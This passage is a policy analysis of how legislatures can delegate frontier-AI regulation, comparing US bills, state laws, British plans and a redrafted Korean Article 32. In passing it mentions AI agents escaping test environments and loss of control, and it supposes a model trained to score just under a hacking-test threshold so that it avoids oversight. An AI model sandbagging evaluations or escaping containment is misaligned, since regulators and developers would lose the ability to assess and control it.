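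| Arbitrary and capricious | The agency never explained why it needs approvals as well as tests | Its published reasons and evidence | Depends on the evidence |

The agency would have a better case than OSHA had, because this statute is specifically about the safety of frontier AI, whereas Covid was a danger in everyday life as well as at work. But when Congress wants a licensing system, it normally creates one explicitly, as it did for nuclear power plants. The court reasoned similarly in the tariff case, noting that other statutes that let presidents impose tariffs mention duties. Judges might accept testing and reporting requirements under the one-line instruction but reject a ban on releasing models without approval.

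The non-delegation challenge has some chance of success. Consumers' Research argued in 2025 that Congress may not announce vague aspirations and let an agency write the rules to achieve them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The FCC won largely because its statute, unlike the one-line instruction, contained much more than an aspiration. Even so, a court would probably read the instruction narrowly rather than strike it down.

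Congress could reduce most of these risks by writing something like this:

> (1) No one may release a covered model in the United States without a licence from the Administrator.
>
> (2) A covered model is a general-purpose AI model that meets technical conditions that the Administrator sets by regulation and updates as needed. The conditions may concern training compute, measured capabilities, access to tools, or any other feature relevant to the hazards in paragraph (3). Until the first regulations take effect, the condition is that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.
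>
> (3) The Administrator shall refuse a licence if releasing the model would create a substantial hazard, as defined by regulations, that it will help people cause mass casualties, disable critical infrastructure, or escape its developer's control. The Administrator shall grant all other applications.
>
> (4) Before changing the conditions, the Administrator shall publish the evidence and take comments for 30 days. If waiting would create a serious danger, the Administrator may change them immediately for up to 180 days and take comments during that time.

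Paragraph (1) expressly grants the disputed power, which is the best protection against a major questions challenge. Paragraph (2) requires the agency to define the term, as in the nuclear example, and expressly allows it to switch from compute to capabilities, so LawAI's hypothetical developer would have a much weaker case. The listed hazards give the agency a policy and boundaries. They also prevent an Administrator from refusing a licence because the president dislikes a chatbot's political views. The time limit in paragraph (4) follows a tariff statute that allows a temporary surcharge of up to 15 per cent for 150 days.

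The agency would still have to give good reasons for each decision, and it would have less freedom than the one-line instruction seemed to offer. If models became dangerous in a way that paragraph (3) doesn't mention, such as by destabilising financial markets, the Administrator would have to go back to Congress. The redraft may also be harder to pass, because legislators who disagree about licensing can all vote to make AI safe, but many of them would vote against paragraph (1).

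### Democratic choice or delay

Defenders of the doctrines think the law should require this vote, because whether companies need the government's permission to release software is a major political decision, and voters can hold members of Congress responsible for it. A vague power to ensure safety would also pass to every later president, who might use it to punish a critic or favour a friendly company. The doctrines also do not help only one party. *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) points out that conservatives had used the major questions doctrine against environmental policies before it helped to defeat Trump's tariffs.

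Critics answer that Congress often writes broadly because it can't predict what officials will need. Kagan made this point in *West Virginia*, arguing that the Clean Air Act would soon have become obsolete without flexibility. LawAI expects agencies to regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits.

Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI progress. The tariff case took about a year from the first tariffs to the ruling, even though the court expedited it. The telephone case took three and a half years. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a given model after that long with about 1/47 of the compute. Agencies can usually enforce a rule during a lawsuit, but judges sometimes suspend it. The Supreme Court suspended the EPA's power plant rule in 2016, and the rule never took effect.

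The critics are right that an agency could hardly stretch an old or vague statute to cover a new danger from AI. Their argument is weaker against a new act with express powers, since the court has repeatedly accepted such delegations. A more lasting problem is that a developer can challenge every new safety rule, while a member of the public can rarely force an agency to enforce an existing one. American law therefore offers little remedy for the inaction seen in Korea.

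### Other countries

These rulings don't apply directly elsewhere, because they interpret American statutes and the US Constitution. *Slaughter* would change nothing in Korea, where the president can already replace the minister who runs MSIT. Other legal systems have their own limits on delegation. Korea's constitution requires an act to define specifically what it leaves to a presidential decree, and the Constitutional Court can strike down an act that delegates too much. Japan's cabinet needs statutory authority to create duties or penalties. The EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and the Court of Justice enforces that limit. Korea's AI act expressly leaves the compute threshold to a decree, so a Korean developer would have little reason to argue, as an American one might, that the government had no power to set it.

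## Proposals for a frontier AI regulator with broad rulemaking power

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had drafted three proposals for a federal AI regulator: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next Congress.

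### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the frontier part as a separate bill seven weeks later. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called that fast for Congress on any subject.

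The July bill gave rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this official would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will identify and reduce serious risks. The Under Secretary would also license the private auditors who check the companies' work. The bill counted loss of control as a reportable incident, separately from harm, so it probably covered an agent that escaped from a test environment but did no damage. Korea's draft notice may miss such a case. The Commerce Department could also suspend a model's deployment by emergency order, as Whitford reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026).

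In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the July bill for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place.

Targeted News Service reported that Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like Trahan's bill, the MONITOR Act relies on private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to test the models.

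Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The sponsors call the bill a floor for state laws and stress that regulators could adapt it as the technology changes, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

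The bill would also give an unusually broad power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's small testing body. CAISI could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or the resources companies put into development, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Critics of skeleton bills could object that Congress would be leaving officials to decide a main policy question, whether to slow AI down. Safety advocates have a different reason to worry, because CAISI could decide never to set a limit.

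Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match today's models with about a fifth of the compute by the end of those 18 months. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they would use about 11 times as much compute as they do today. The White House has moved much faster without a new statute. Its SI Force recently gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

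### A floor that cannot fall

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a fuller design in August 2026. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover a developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

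The statute would name five risks that every developer's safety framework must address:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

The regulator could add risks to this list but not remove any. It would also set minimum standards for the frameworks and update them regularly. Officials could relax a technical requirement if safety science advanced, but they could never reduce the public's margin of safety.

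ARI would let a regulator tighten the rules more freely than it could loosen them. But there is no agreed way to measure a margin of safety. If the regulator replaced two weeks of outside testing with a three-day automated test that found more faults, developers would call this an improvement, but some critics would say it reduced the margin. A cautious regulator might also set its first standards low because it couldn't easily loosen them later.

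For dangers that the standards don't anticipate, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. If examiners discovered on a Monday morning that a model was breaking into outside networks, the procedure would run like this:

1. An official in an office named by the statute orders the developer to switch the model off, and the order takes effect immediately.
2. By Thursday morning, 72 hours later, the government must ask a court for an extension, or the order lapses.
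3. If the government asks in time, the order stays in force while the court hurries to decide. It still lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period.
4. The court can uphold the order only if there is substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

The government could probably meet the last condition in this case. It would have more trouble with a model that might help someone make a pathogen, when nobody has yet tried.

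Government examiners would test every covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the start. Private auditors could later do some of this work, but only officials would judge whether a company's framework was good enough. Developers would report how much of their research AI was doing, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so opponents who couldn't repeal it might still end it by blocking a renewal vote.

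| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who regulates** | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Department, or several agencies |
| **Main duty in the statute** | Transparency and outside audits | Approval before release | Tests before internal use or release | A safety framework that covers five risks |
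| **What the regulator can add** | In the July version, minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for auditors | A system of evaluations | Safety standards and limits on the growth of capabilities | Higher standards, new risks and a new threshold |
| **Who tests models** | Private auditors | Private auditors | Government evaluators | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private auditors |
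| **Power to block** | Government can stop a dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Emergency order, then a court |

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes basing regulation on the developer instead of its largest model. The rules could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development each year, for example $1 billion. The company's duties would apply to all its frontier work, including models it keeps for its own use and products that combine several models.

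This would settle the earlier fine-tuning case more sensibly than Korea's draft notice does. Company A trained its model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the Korean threshold, and company B's fine-tuning pushed the model over it. At the prices assumed earlier, A's training run cost about $125 million. A developer that can afford this probably spends far more on staff, experiments and other models, so its total spending may well pass $1 billion. B's fine-tuning cost $17 million, so B would be covered only if it also had a large AI research budget.

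A spending test also doesn't weaken each time developers find a more efficient way to train models. But it can miss a developer that spends little. At the same prices, the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3 would cost less than $5 million. If testers found such a model dangerous, the test would cover its developer only if the rest of its research was expensive. A regulator would still need a way to deal with a single dangerous model from a small company.

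### California and New York

After the dispute over California's SB 1047, state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, place similar duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The June federal draft copied much of this. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft's framework rules closely track the state laws. Those rules covered risk thresholds, internal use and the security of model weights, and would have required developers to review their frameworks every year and publish material changes within 30 days.

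Neither state guarantees that a company's framework is good enough, a gap ARI has complained about. Neither state lets officials stop a release either. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped this ban.

California put the duties in the statute and told its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature can ignore them. New York instead created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and charge large developers for its costs.

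| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can change the rules** | The legislature, on officials' advice | The new office, within the limits of the act |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later breaches |
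| **Signature** | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, with amendments in March 2026 |
| **Duties begin** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Time from signature to duties** | About three months | Just over a year |

California put binding duties into effect four times as fast as New York, and much faster than Korea or the EU. It could do so because the duties were light, several large developers already published safety frameworks, and no agency had to write rules first.

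New York's office should be able to act faster later, when something needs to change. If California officials learned in February 2027 that companies were leaving an important danger out of their incident reports, they might not make a recommendation until the end of the year. The legislature could then pass a bill by the end of August 2028, to take effect in January 2029. New York's office could start on a new rule immediately. But it would probably still need the legislature to lower the 10^26 threshold, which is set in the act, so New York may be no more flexible than California in dealing with drift.

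Neither system has had a real test. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the day New York's duties begin.

### The British debate

In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. The Prime Minister's Office set out a plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

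A defender of this order could say that most frontier developers are American and might delay their British launches if Britain alone required a licence. Shared principles would make a later British law easier to enforce and harder to portray as hostile to business. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and an agreement all of them accept is likely to be vague. Such an agreement also couldn't give Britain's AISI a legal right to test models before release.

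Ministers could draft the bill while they negotiate. If they wait for a G20 agreement late in 2027, Parliament is unlikely to pass a bill before 2028, and a regulator with the enforcement powers the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would then still have to recruit staff. Burnham himself has warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, which is a reason not to leave the regulator until after an agreement.

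### Capture and expertise

Companies have good reason to influence a regulator with broad powers, and they also try to influence the statute that creates it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. Google and OpenAI have published their own blueprints.

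A frontier regulator would supervise only about five leading developers, which are also the most likely future employers of its staff. ARI proposes limits on staff moving between the regulator and the developers. Developers would pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Auditors would rotate, and in the final phase the government would choose one of the two auditors for each risk.

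These rules would make it harder for a developer to buy a lenient audit. Without rules like these, private auditing would be a weak point in any bill, since a developer that could choose and pay its own auditor would have reason to avoid strict ones. ARI's safeguards wouldn't help much, though, if the minister in charge wanted light rules.

Expertise is a more immediate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposal to make releases depend on an evaluation will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

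Supporters of a regulator answer that Congress can pay for expertise. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). That would come to $20 million a year for each of five developers, which is a serious budget for testing, though the full $100 million is less than the $139 million assumed earlier for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

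The effect of a staff shortage would depend on the bill. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator with too few experts would delay safe models or approve models without reviewing them properly. Under the FRONTIER Act, models could go on sale unless officials intervened, so an understaffed regulator would be more likely to miss a dangerous one.

### Large companies and political control

Licensing burdens small developers more than large ones. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million per model, they would add 2 per cent to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion and 20 per cent to those of one that spends $100 million. An established company could also keep selling its approved models while a newcomer waited for a decision. CSIS notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, which Stigler's theory would have predicted.

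The usual reply to the complaint about competition is to exempt smaller companies. ARI would exempt developers that spend less than $100 million a year on training, and the June draft exempted those with revenue of $50 million or less, according to FPF. These exemptions largely answer the complaint, but they reduce safety somewhat, because as training becomes more efficient, more of the exempt companies will be able to build models that once required a licence. The regulator will then have to either impose the burden of regulation on these companies or leave them exempt.

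A single approval office could also give a president considerable power over AI companies. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in 2026, until the Trump administration allowed a broad launch. It thinks OpenAI had taken note of the government's use of export controls against Anthropic. ARI says the administration regularly blocks releases based on criteria it hasn't specified.

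Supporters of a statute can cite the same events in its favor. The government already controls releases with few limits, so a law with published criteria and quick access to a judge would constrain that power. All three bills also leave room for stronger state laws, so a lenient or partisan federal regulator wouldn't be the only one overseeing developers. This reply is persuasive about formal orders. But a developer that sells to the government and needs its approval for the next model may not want to sue over the last one, so it could keep agreeing to requests that no court would uphold.

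### A dedicated regulator or a ministry that promotes AI

All three federal bills would put the regulator in a department whose job includes helping American business, so none would fully separate safety from promotion. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also let the Commerce Secretary choose the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, although the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress couldn't have protected the Under Secretary from dismissal by the president in any case.

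A large ministry already has lawyers, a budget and a minister in the cabinet, so it can start sooner than a new agency. Officials who fund AI projects may also understand developers better. A small separate regulator could lack political allies when the government cuts spending, and it would depend heavily on the few companies it supervised.

At a ministry such as Korea's MSIT, a safety test could threaten a project that the minister has promised to deliver, and senior officials could settle the conflict before anyone outside heard about it. If a separate agency did the testing, the minister would have to persuade or overrule it, and the disagreement would be more likely to become public. A dedicated regulator also has no growth target, so legislators can judge it mainly on safety.

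Korea and Japan have already separated regulation from promotion in nuclear power. Korea's science ministry used to both promote nuclear technology and regulate its safety, and Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear energy. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Korea moved safety regulation to a new body that October, and Japan did the same in September 2012. A separate regulator can still miss a serious danger, since the United States had separated the two jobs in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Japan could assign frontier AI regulation to a separate body in the bill it is now drafting. Korea would need to amend its act to transfer responsibility for Article 32 from MSIT.

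## Ways to write a statute so that delegated power is used for safety

A separate regulator would have fewer reasons than MSIT to be lenient with developers, but it could still leave its powers unused. Legislators can word the act to make this harder. American lawmakers have tried several ways of doing so since the 1970s, mostly in environmental law, and the results suggest which would help with frontier AI.

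### Duties and deadlines

The smallest change is to write that the agency "shall" make a rule, rather than that it "may". In the United States, someone harmed by a missing rule can ask a court to order the agency to make it, but only if the statute requires the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes a lawsuit over river herring and shad, which the plaintiffs thought were overfished. The court rejected the claim because the statute said that the Commerce Secretary "may" prepare a plan to protect such fish if the regional council didn't. Yackee and Yackee found that the Interior Department made rules more often when a statute required them.

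If a statute only requires an agency to review its rules, the agency may never have to reach a decision. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department began to review its environmental procedures for offshore drilling, and more than six years later it had not reached a decision. A court held that its legal duty to "continue to review" the procedures didn't oblige it to finish. An AI act that required a minister to "review" a compute threshold could fail in the same way, so it should require a published decision by a fixed date.

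Korean courts have dealt with a similar failure. From 1998, a government decree exempted shops smaller than 300 square metres, the great majority of shops, from having to provide access for disabled people. In December 2024 the Supreme Court held that the government had broken the law by leaving this limit unchanged for so long. It awarded disabled plaintiffs 100,000 won (about $70) each, more than two years after the government had lowered the limit.

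With a statutory deadline, a court can tell when an agency is late. American agencies finish rules a few months sooner on average when they have a deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service. But they often miss their deadlines, and have missed more than 1,400 according to Mastrodimos (2023). In 2010 Congress gave financial regulators nine months to write rules on bankers' pay, and they have never finished them (Lipton, *Statutory Hammers*, 2026). Pressure from elsewhere in government can also cause delay. When EPA missed a March 1985 deadline for rules on underground tanks, plaintiffs sued and alleged that the White House budget office had unlawfully interfered (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

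American courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a statutory deadline. Some hold that they must order the agency to act, even if it lacked the money to meet the deadline. Courts in Washington, DC, weigh the agency's other priorities. They refused to help a maker of generic drugs whose application had waited longer than the 180 days allowed, because speeding it up would only have delayed other applicants. Sylvester (2024) argues in *Compelling Compliance* that every court should strictly enforce clear deadlines. But a court could still only order the agency to make a rule, and the agency could respond with a weak one.

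### Default rules

The legislature can write a strict default rule, or hammer clause, into the act that takes effect on a set date unless the regulator has replaced it. Nobody then needs to sue to enforce the deadline, and companies that would normally benefit from delay have a reason to help the regulator finish its replacement.

Suppose complying with a notice on frontier safety would cost a developer $6 million a year. If no duties apply until the ministry issues the notice, each month of delay saves the developer $500,000. Now suppose the act requires outside testing, at $18 million a year, until the notice is issued. Each month of delay then costs the developer $1 million more than complying with the notice would.

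Congress tried this in 1984. EPA had issued its basic rules on hazardous waste two to five years late, so Congress set it 76 new deadlines and attached hammers to eight of them. GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, found that, of the deadlines that had passed by April 1988, EPA had completed the work for three of the four with hammers but only 24 of the 62 without. The fourth hammer concerned 150 requests for exemption. EPA had decided 147 by the deadline, and the temporary exemptions for the other three ended automatically. GAO found a similarly poor record under a 1986 law on cleaning up old waste sites, where 35 of the 62 deadlines due by September 1988 had passed without the required action.

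Four hammers are too few to prove much. The best-known hammers provide better evidence. They banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in or on land unless EPA set treatment standards for the waste in time. For wastes it listed as hazardous after 1984, EPA had to set the same kind of standards without the threat of a ban.

| Wastes | Deadline | Default if EPA did nothing | What EPA did |
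|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban | Issued the rule one day early |
| Certain liquid and other wastes | 8 July 1987 | Ban | Issued the rule on the day |
| First third of the remaining list | 8 August 1988 | Restrictions on landfill | Issued a rule on the day, but without standards for some wastes |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Restrictions on landfill | Its rule took effect on the day, again without standards for some wastes |
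| Final third, and any left over | 8 May 1990 | Ban | Issued the rule on the day |
| Wastes listed after 1984 | Six months after listing | None | Missed the deadlines; issued four rules between 1991 and 1998, after lawsuits |

The dates come from EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989), a 1990 EPA press release, and EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

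Under the landfill restrictions, known as "soft hammers", a company could still bury untreated waste in a landfill that met a certain standard if it certified that it had no practical alternative. The soft hammers put less pressure on EPA, and the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. WASTE DISPOSAL DEADLINES APPROACHING* quoted a view that they had made the whole programme seem less severe than expected.

Even a rule issued on time may not protect anyone for a while. EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country had too little treatment capacity, and it did so for about 73 per cent of the wastes covered by the final rule, according to its *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1992). An AI act that excused developers when too few outside testers were available could delay protection in the same way, because few organisations can test a frontier model.

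Lipton compares two parts of the law that Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The law set strict mortgage-lending standards that would take effect unless a new consumer agency issued its own rules within 18 months. Lenders supplied data, the agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans, and nobody sued. Lenders' associations later defended the rules before the Supreme Court. In the other part, Congress required only that debit-card fees be "reasonable and proportional" to costs. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the payment. A judge struck the rule down in 2025, and the case was on appeal as of March 2026.

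The default may not explain the whole difference. Mortgage lenders had just helped cause a crisis and were badly placed to resist. Shops that wanted a lower cap brought the first lawsuit over card fees, and they might have sued anyway. Sylvester adds that legislators may never agree on a detailed default, and that a poor one could take effect through no fault of the regulator. For frontier models, a simple procedure would be a safer default than a technical standard. For example, until the ministry issued its own rules, the act could require an outside test and a 30-day wait before release.

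### Triggers tied to capabilities

A compute threshold is a crude trigger. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators write many more triggers, based on what models can do and how they affect society. A trigger would start a duty at a set point, and a sliding scale would make the duty stricter as models improve. Where nobody knows whether AI will help or harm, a "decision tree" would prepare a law for each outcome. One branch might raise unemployment benefits if jobs disappeared, and another might cut subsidies to companies if jobs grew. Skladany also proposes barring developers from training models on research about people's psychological weaknesses once the models reach a set benchmark. Developers would know beforehand what each advance would require of them, which should appeal to people who want legal certainty.

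OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already make voluntary "if-then commitments" to apply particular safeguards if a model shows particular dangerous abilities. Skladany thinks these are insufficient because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties, and let each company decide what is safe enough. He leaves the hardest part, choosing the benchmarks, to legislators and their advisers.

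Automatic triggers have a longer history in American unemployment insurance. Extra weeks of benefits begin when a state's unemployment rate is high enough and also well above its level in earlier years. In 2012 this trigger worked as written but failed many of the people it was meant to help. Many states lost the extra weeks because their rates were no longer rising, even though national unemployment was still above 8 per cent.

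AI developers could also game a trigger. Suppose a model needs government approval if it completes half the tasks in an official hacking test. A developer could train the model to stop at 45 per cent, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner when they detected an emissions test. Or the model might score 45 per cent without any such training, and a customer could then add software tools that raise its score to 70. The act could count the best score anyone obtains, before or after release. That would make gaming harder, but some developers would learn of their duties only after release.

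### Review dates and one-way rules

The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years. EPA set its limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 per cent. That was after a Missouri group had sued and a court had set EPA a timetable. A review date gives critics something to enforce in court, but a regulator can still miss it or decide to change nothing.

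A legislature can also make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. American law forbids the Energy Department to weaken its efficiency standards for household appliances. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration published a standard that would make central air conditioners 30 per cent more efficient. The Bush administration replaced it with one requiring a 20 per cent improvement, but a federal appeals court struck the replacement down in 2004. The original standard therefore fared better after a change of government than the AI Diffusion Rule did. The EU's veto over new compute thresholds does not favour safety in this way, because it can block both looser and stricter thresholds.

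An absolute ban on loosening rules suits air conditioners better than AI, because the regulator would have to keep an AI test even if it turned out to measure nothing useful. A milder version would let the regulator loosen a rule, but only with stronger evidence or a vote. Under either version, officials could still stop enforcing the rule.

### An adviser the government must answer

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that recommends limits on the country's emissions for five-year periods. If ministers choose a different limit, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, most recently in its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), and ministers must reply. The UK government's *Progress in reducing emissions* responds to the 2025 report and covers 43 recommendations.

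The committee seems to have more influence over targets than over what ministers do to meet them. In June 2026 the government proposed the limit that the committee had advised for a period starting 12 years later. It declined to publish detailed plans for each sector before Parliament approved the figure, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The same month, the committee saw "significant risks" to the country's net-zero targets unless electrification sped up, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026). A science ministry might likewise accept an adviser's compute threshold but not hire anyone to check who has crossed it.

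For AI, the adviser could publish its own estimates of training compute and of what smaller models can now do. It would then be hard for MSIT to claim without explanation that no model met the criteria. Korea's AI Safety Institute has the right expertise, but it is part of a research institute that MSIT oversees, so it would need legal independence and a protected budget.

### Article 32 rewritten

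Korea's Article 32 already contains duties, but its scope depends on conditions in a decree and its methods on a notice. The Assembly could have put more of it in the act:

> (1) From 22 January 2026, the developer of a covered model offered in Korea shall:
>
> (a) notify the Minister within 14 days of learning that the model is covered;
>
> (b) assess and reduce the model's serious risks to life and public safety before release, or within 90 days if the model is already on the market;
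>
> (c) report within 72 hours any serious harm the model causes and any unauthorised access it gains to an outside computer system.
>
> (2) A covered model is a general-purpose AI model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations. The government may lower this threshold by decree.
>
> (3) By 30 June each year, the Minister shall publish an estimate of the compute now needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2026, and a decision, with reasons, to propose a lower threshold or keep the present one.
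>
> (4) The government may raise the threshold, or add a condition that narrows paragraph (2), only after publishing its reasons and evidence and obtaining the National Assembly's consent.
>
> (5) The Minister may add detail by notice. The duties in paragraph (1) apply whether or not the Minister has done so.

Paragraph (4) covers new conditions as well as changes to the threshold, because the cabinet could otherwise leave the threshold at 10^26 and exempt every model it didn't consider state-of-the-art. Requiring the Assembly's consent could cause a constitutional dispute. In 2015, President Park Geun-hye vetoed a bill that would have let the Assembly demand changes to decrees. Drafters could avoid such a dispute by making 10^26 a ceiling in the act, so the government would need an ordinary amendment to raise it.

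### The rewritten article in 2026

| Event | What happened | Under the rewritten article |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January: the act takes effect | MSIT issued guidelines and believed that no model met the criteria | Every general-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP offered in Korea is covered |
| January: the grace period begins | MSIT suspended most investigations and fines | No change |
| 30 June: the first review is due | The decree revision then under way dealt with promotion | MSIT publishes an estimate and defends its threshold |
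| Summer: AI agents break out of test environments | No binding deadline for reports | Reports within 72 hours, if the models are covered |
| August: the second draft notice | BSA asked MSIT to postpone it | Postponement leaves the 72-hour deadline in force |
| August: Kim Sung-won's bill on dangerous models | The bill went to the Assembly | Still needed for models below the threshold |

The clearest difference would have been in who was covered. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at five times the threshold. If that is right, xAI would have had to notify MSIT by about 5 February and finish its risk assessment by 22 April. It couldn't have argued that Grok 4 was no longer state-of-the-art. MSIT would also have had developers' own compute figures, although a company could still have disputed how to count compute.

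The June review would have required MSIT to decide whether to keep the threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from January would have taken about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP by 30 June. MSIT might well have kept the threshold to protect Korean developers, but it would have had to defend that choice in public. BSA's request for delay would also have been worth less to developers, because they could have postponed the stricter 24-hour deadline in the August draft but not the basic duty to report.

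It is less certain that the duty would have covered the agent incidents. Paragraph (1)(c) covers an escape that does no damage, which the actual draft notice may not. But it applies only to models offered in Korea, so a developer testing an unreleased model abroad might not have had to report to MSIT. The Assembly could extend the duty to models a developer intends to release in Korea, though MSIT would find it hard to enforce against a company with no Korean business.

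Enforcement would hardly have changed. The fines and the safety budget would have been just as small, and MSIT could still have chosen not to investigate. The Assembly could have written an end date for the grace period into the act, as EU legislators did, but that wouldn't have made the inspections thorough. It's also unclear whether the Assembly would have passed this version in December 2024, when businesses wanted lighter rules.

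### Rushed rules and repeal

Deadlines can take officials away from more important work. About 2,500 American waste sites may have been leaking in the 1980s, but Congress set no deadline for cleaning them up. EPA gave priority to tasks with deadlines, and GAO warned that the contamination could be getting worse. Hammers can increase this pressure. In 1990 Congress provided that draft rules on food labels would become final if the Food and Drug Administration didn't finish them within 24 months. A case study of this law cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

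MSIT has a small AI policy staff, so it would face the same problem if every part of an AI act had its own deadline. The rewritten article gives officials only one recurring task, the annual review, and an independent adviser could do much of it. A hurried review might still rely on poor estimates, but that would do less harm than a hurried safety test, because MSIT could correct the estimates a year later while the basic duties stayed in force.

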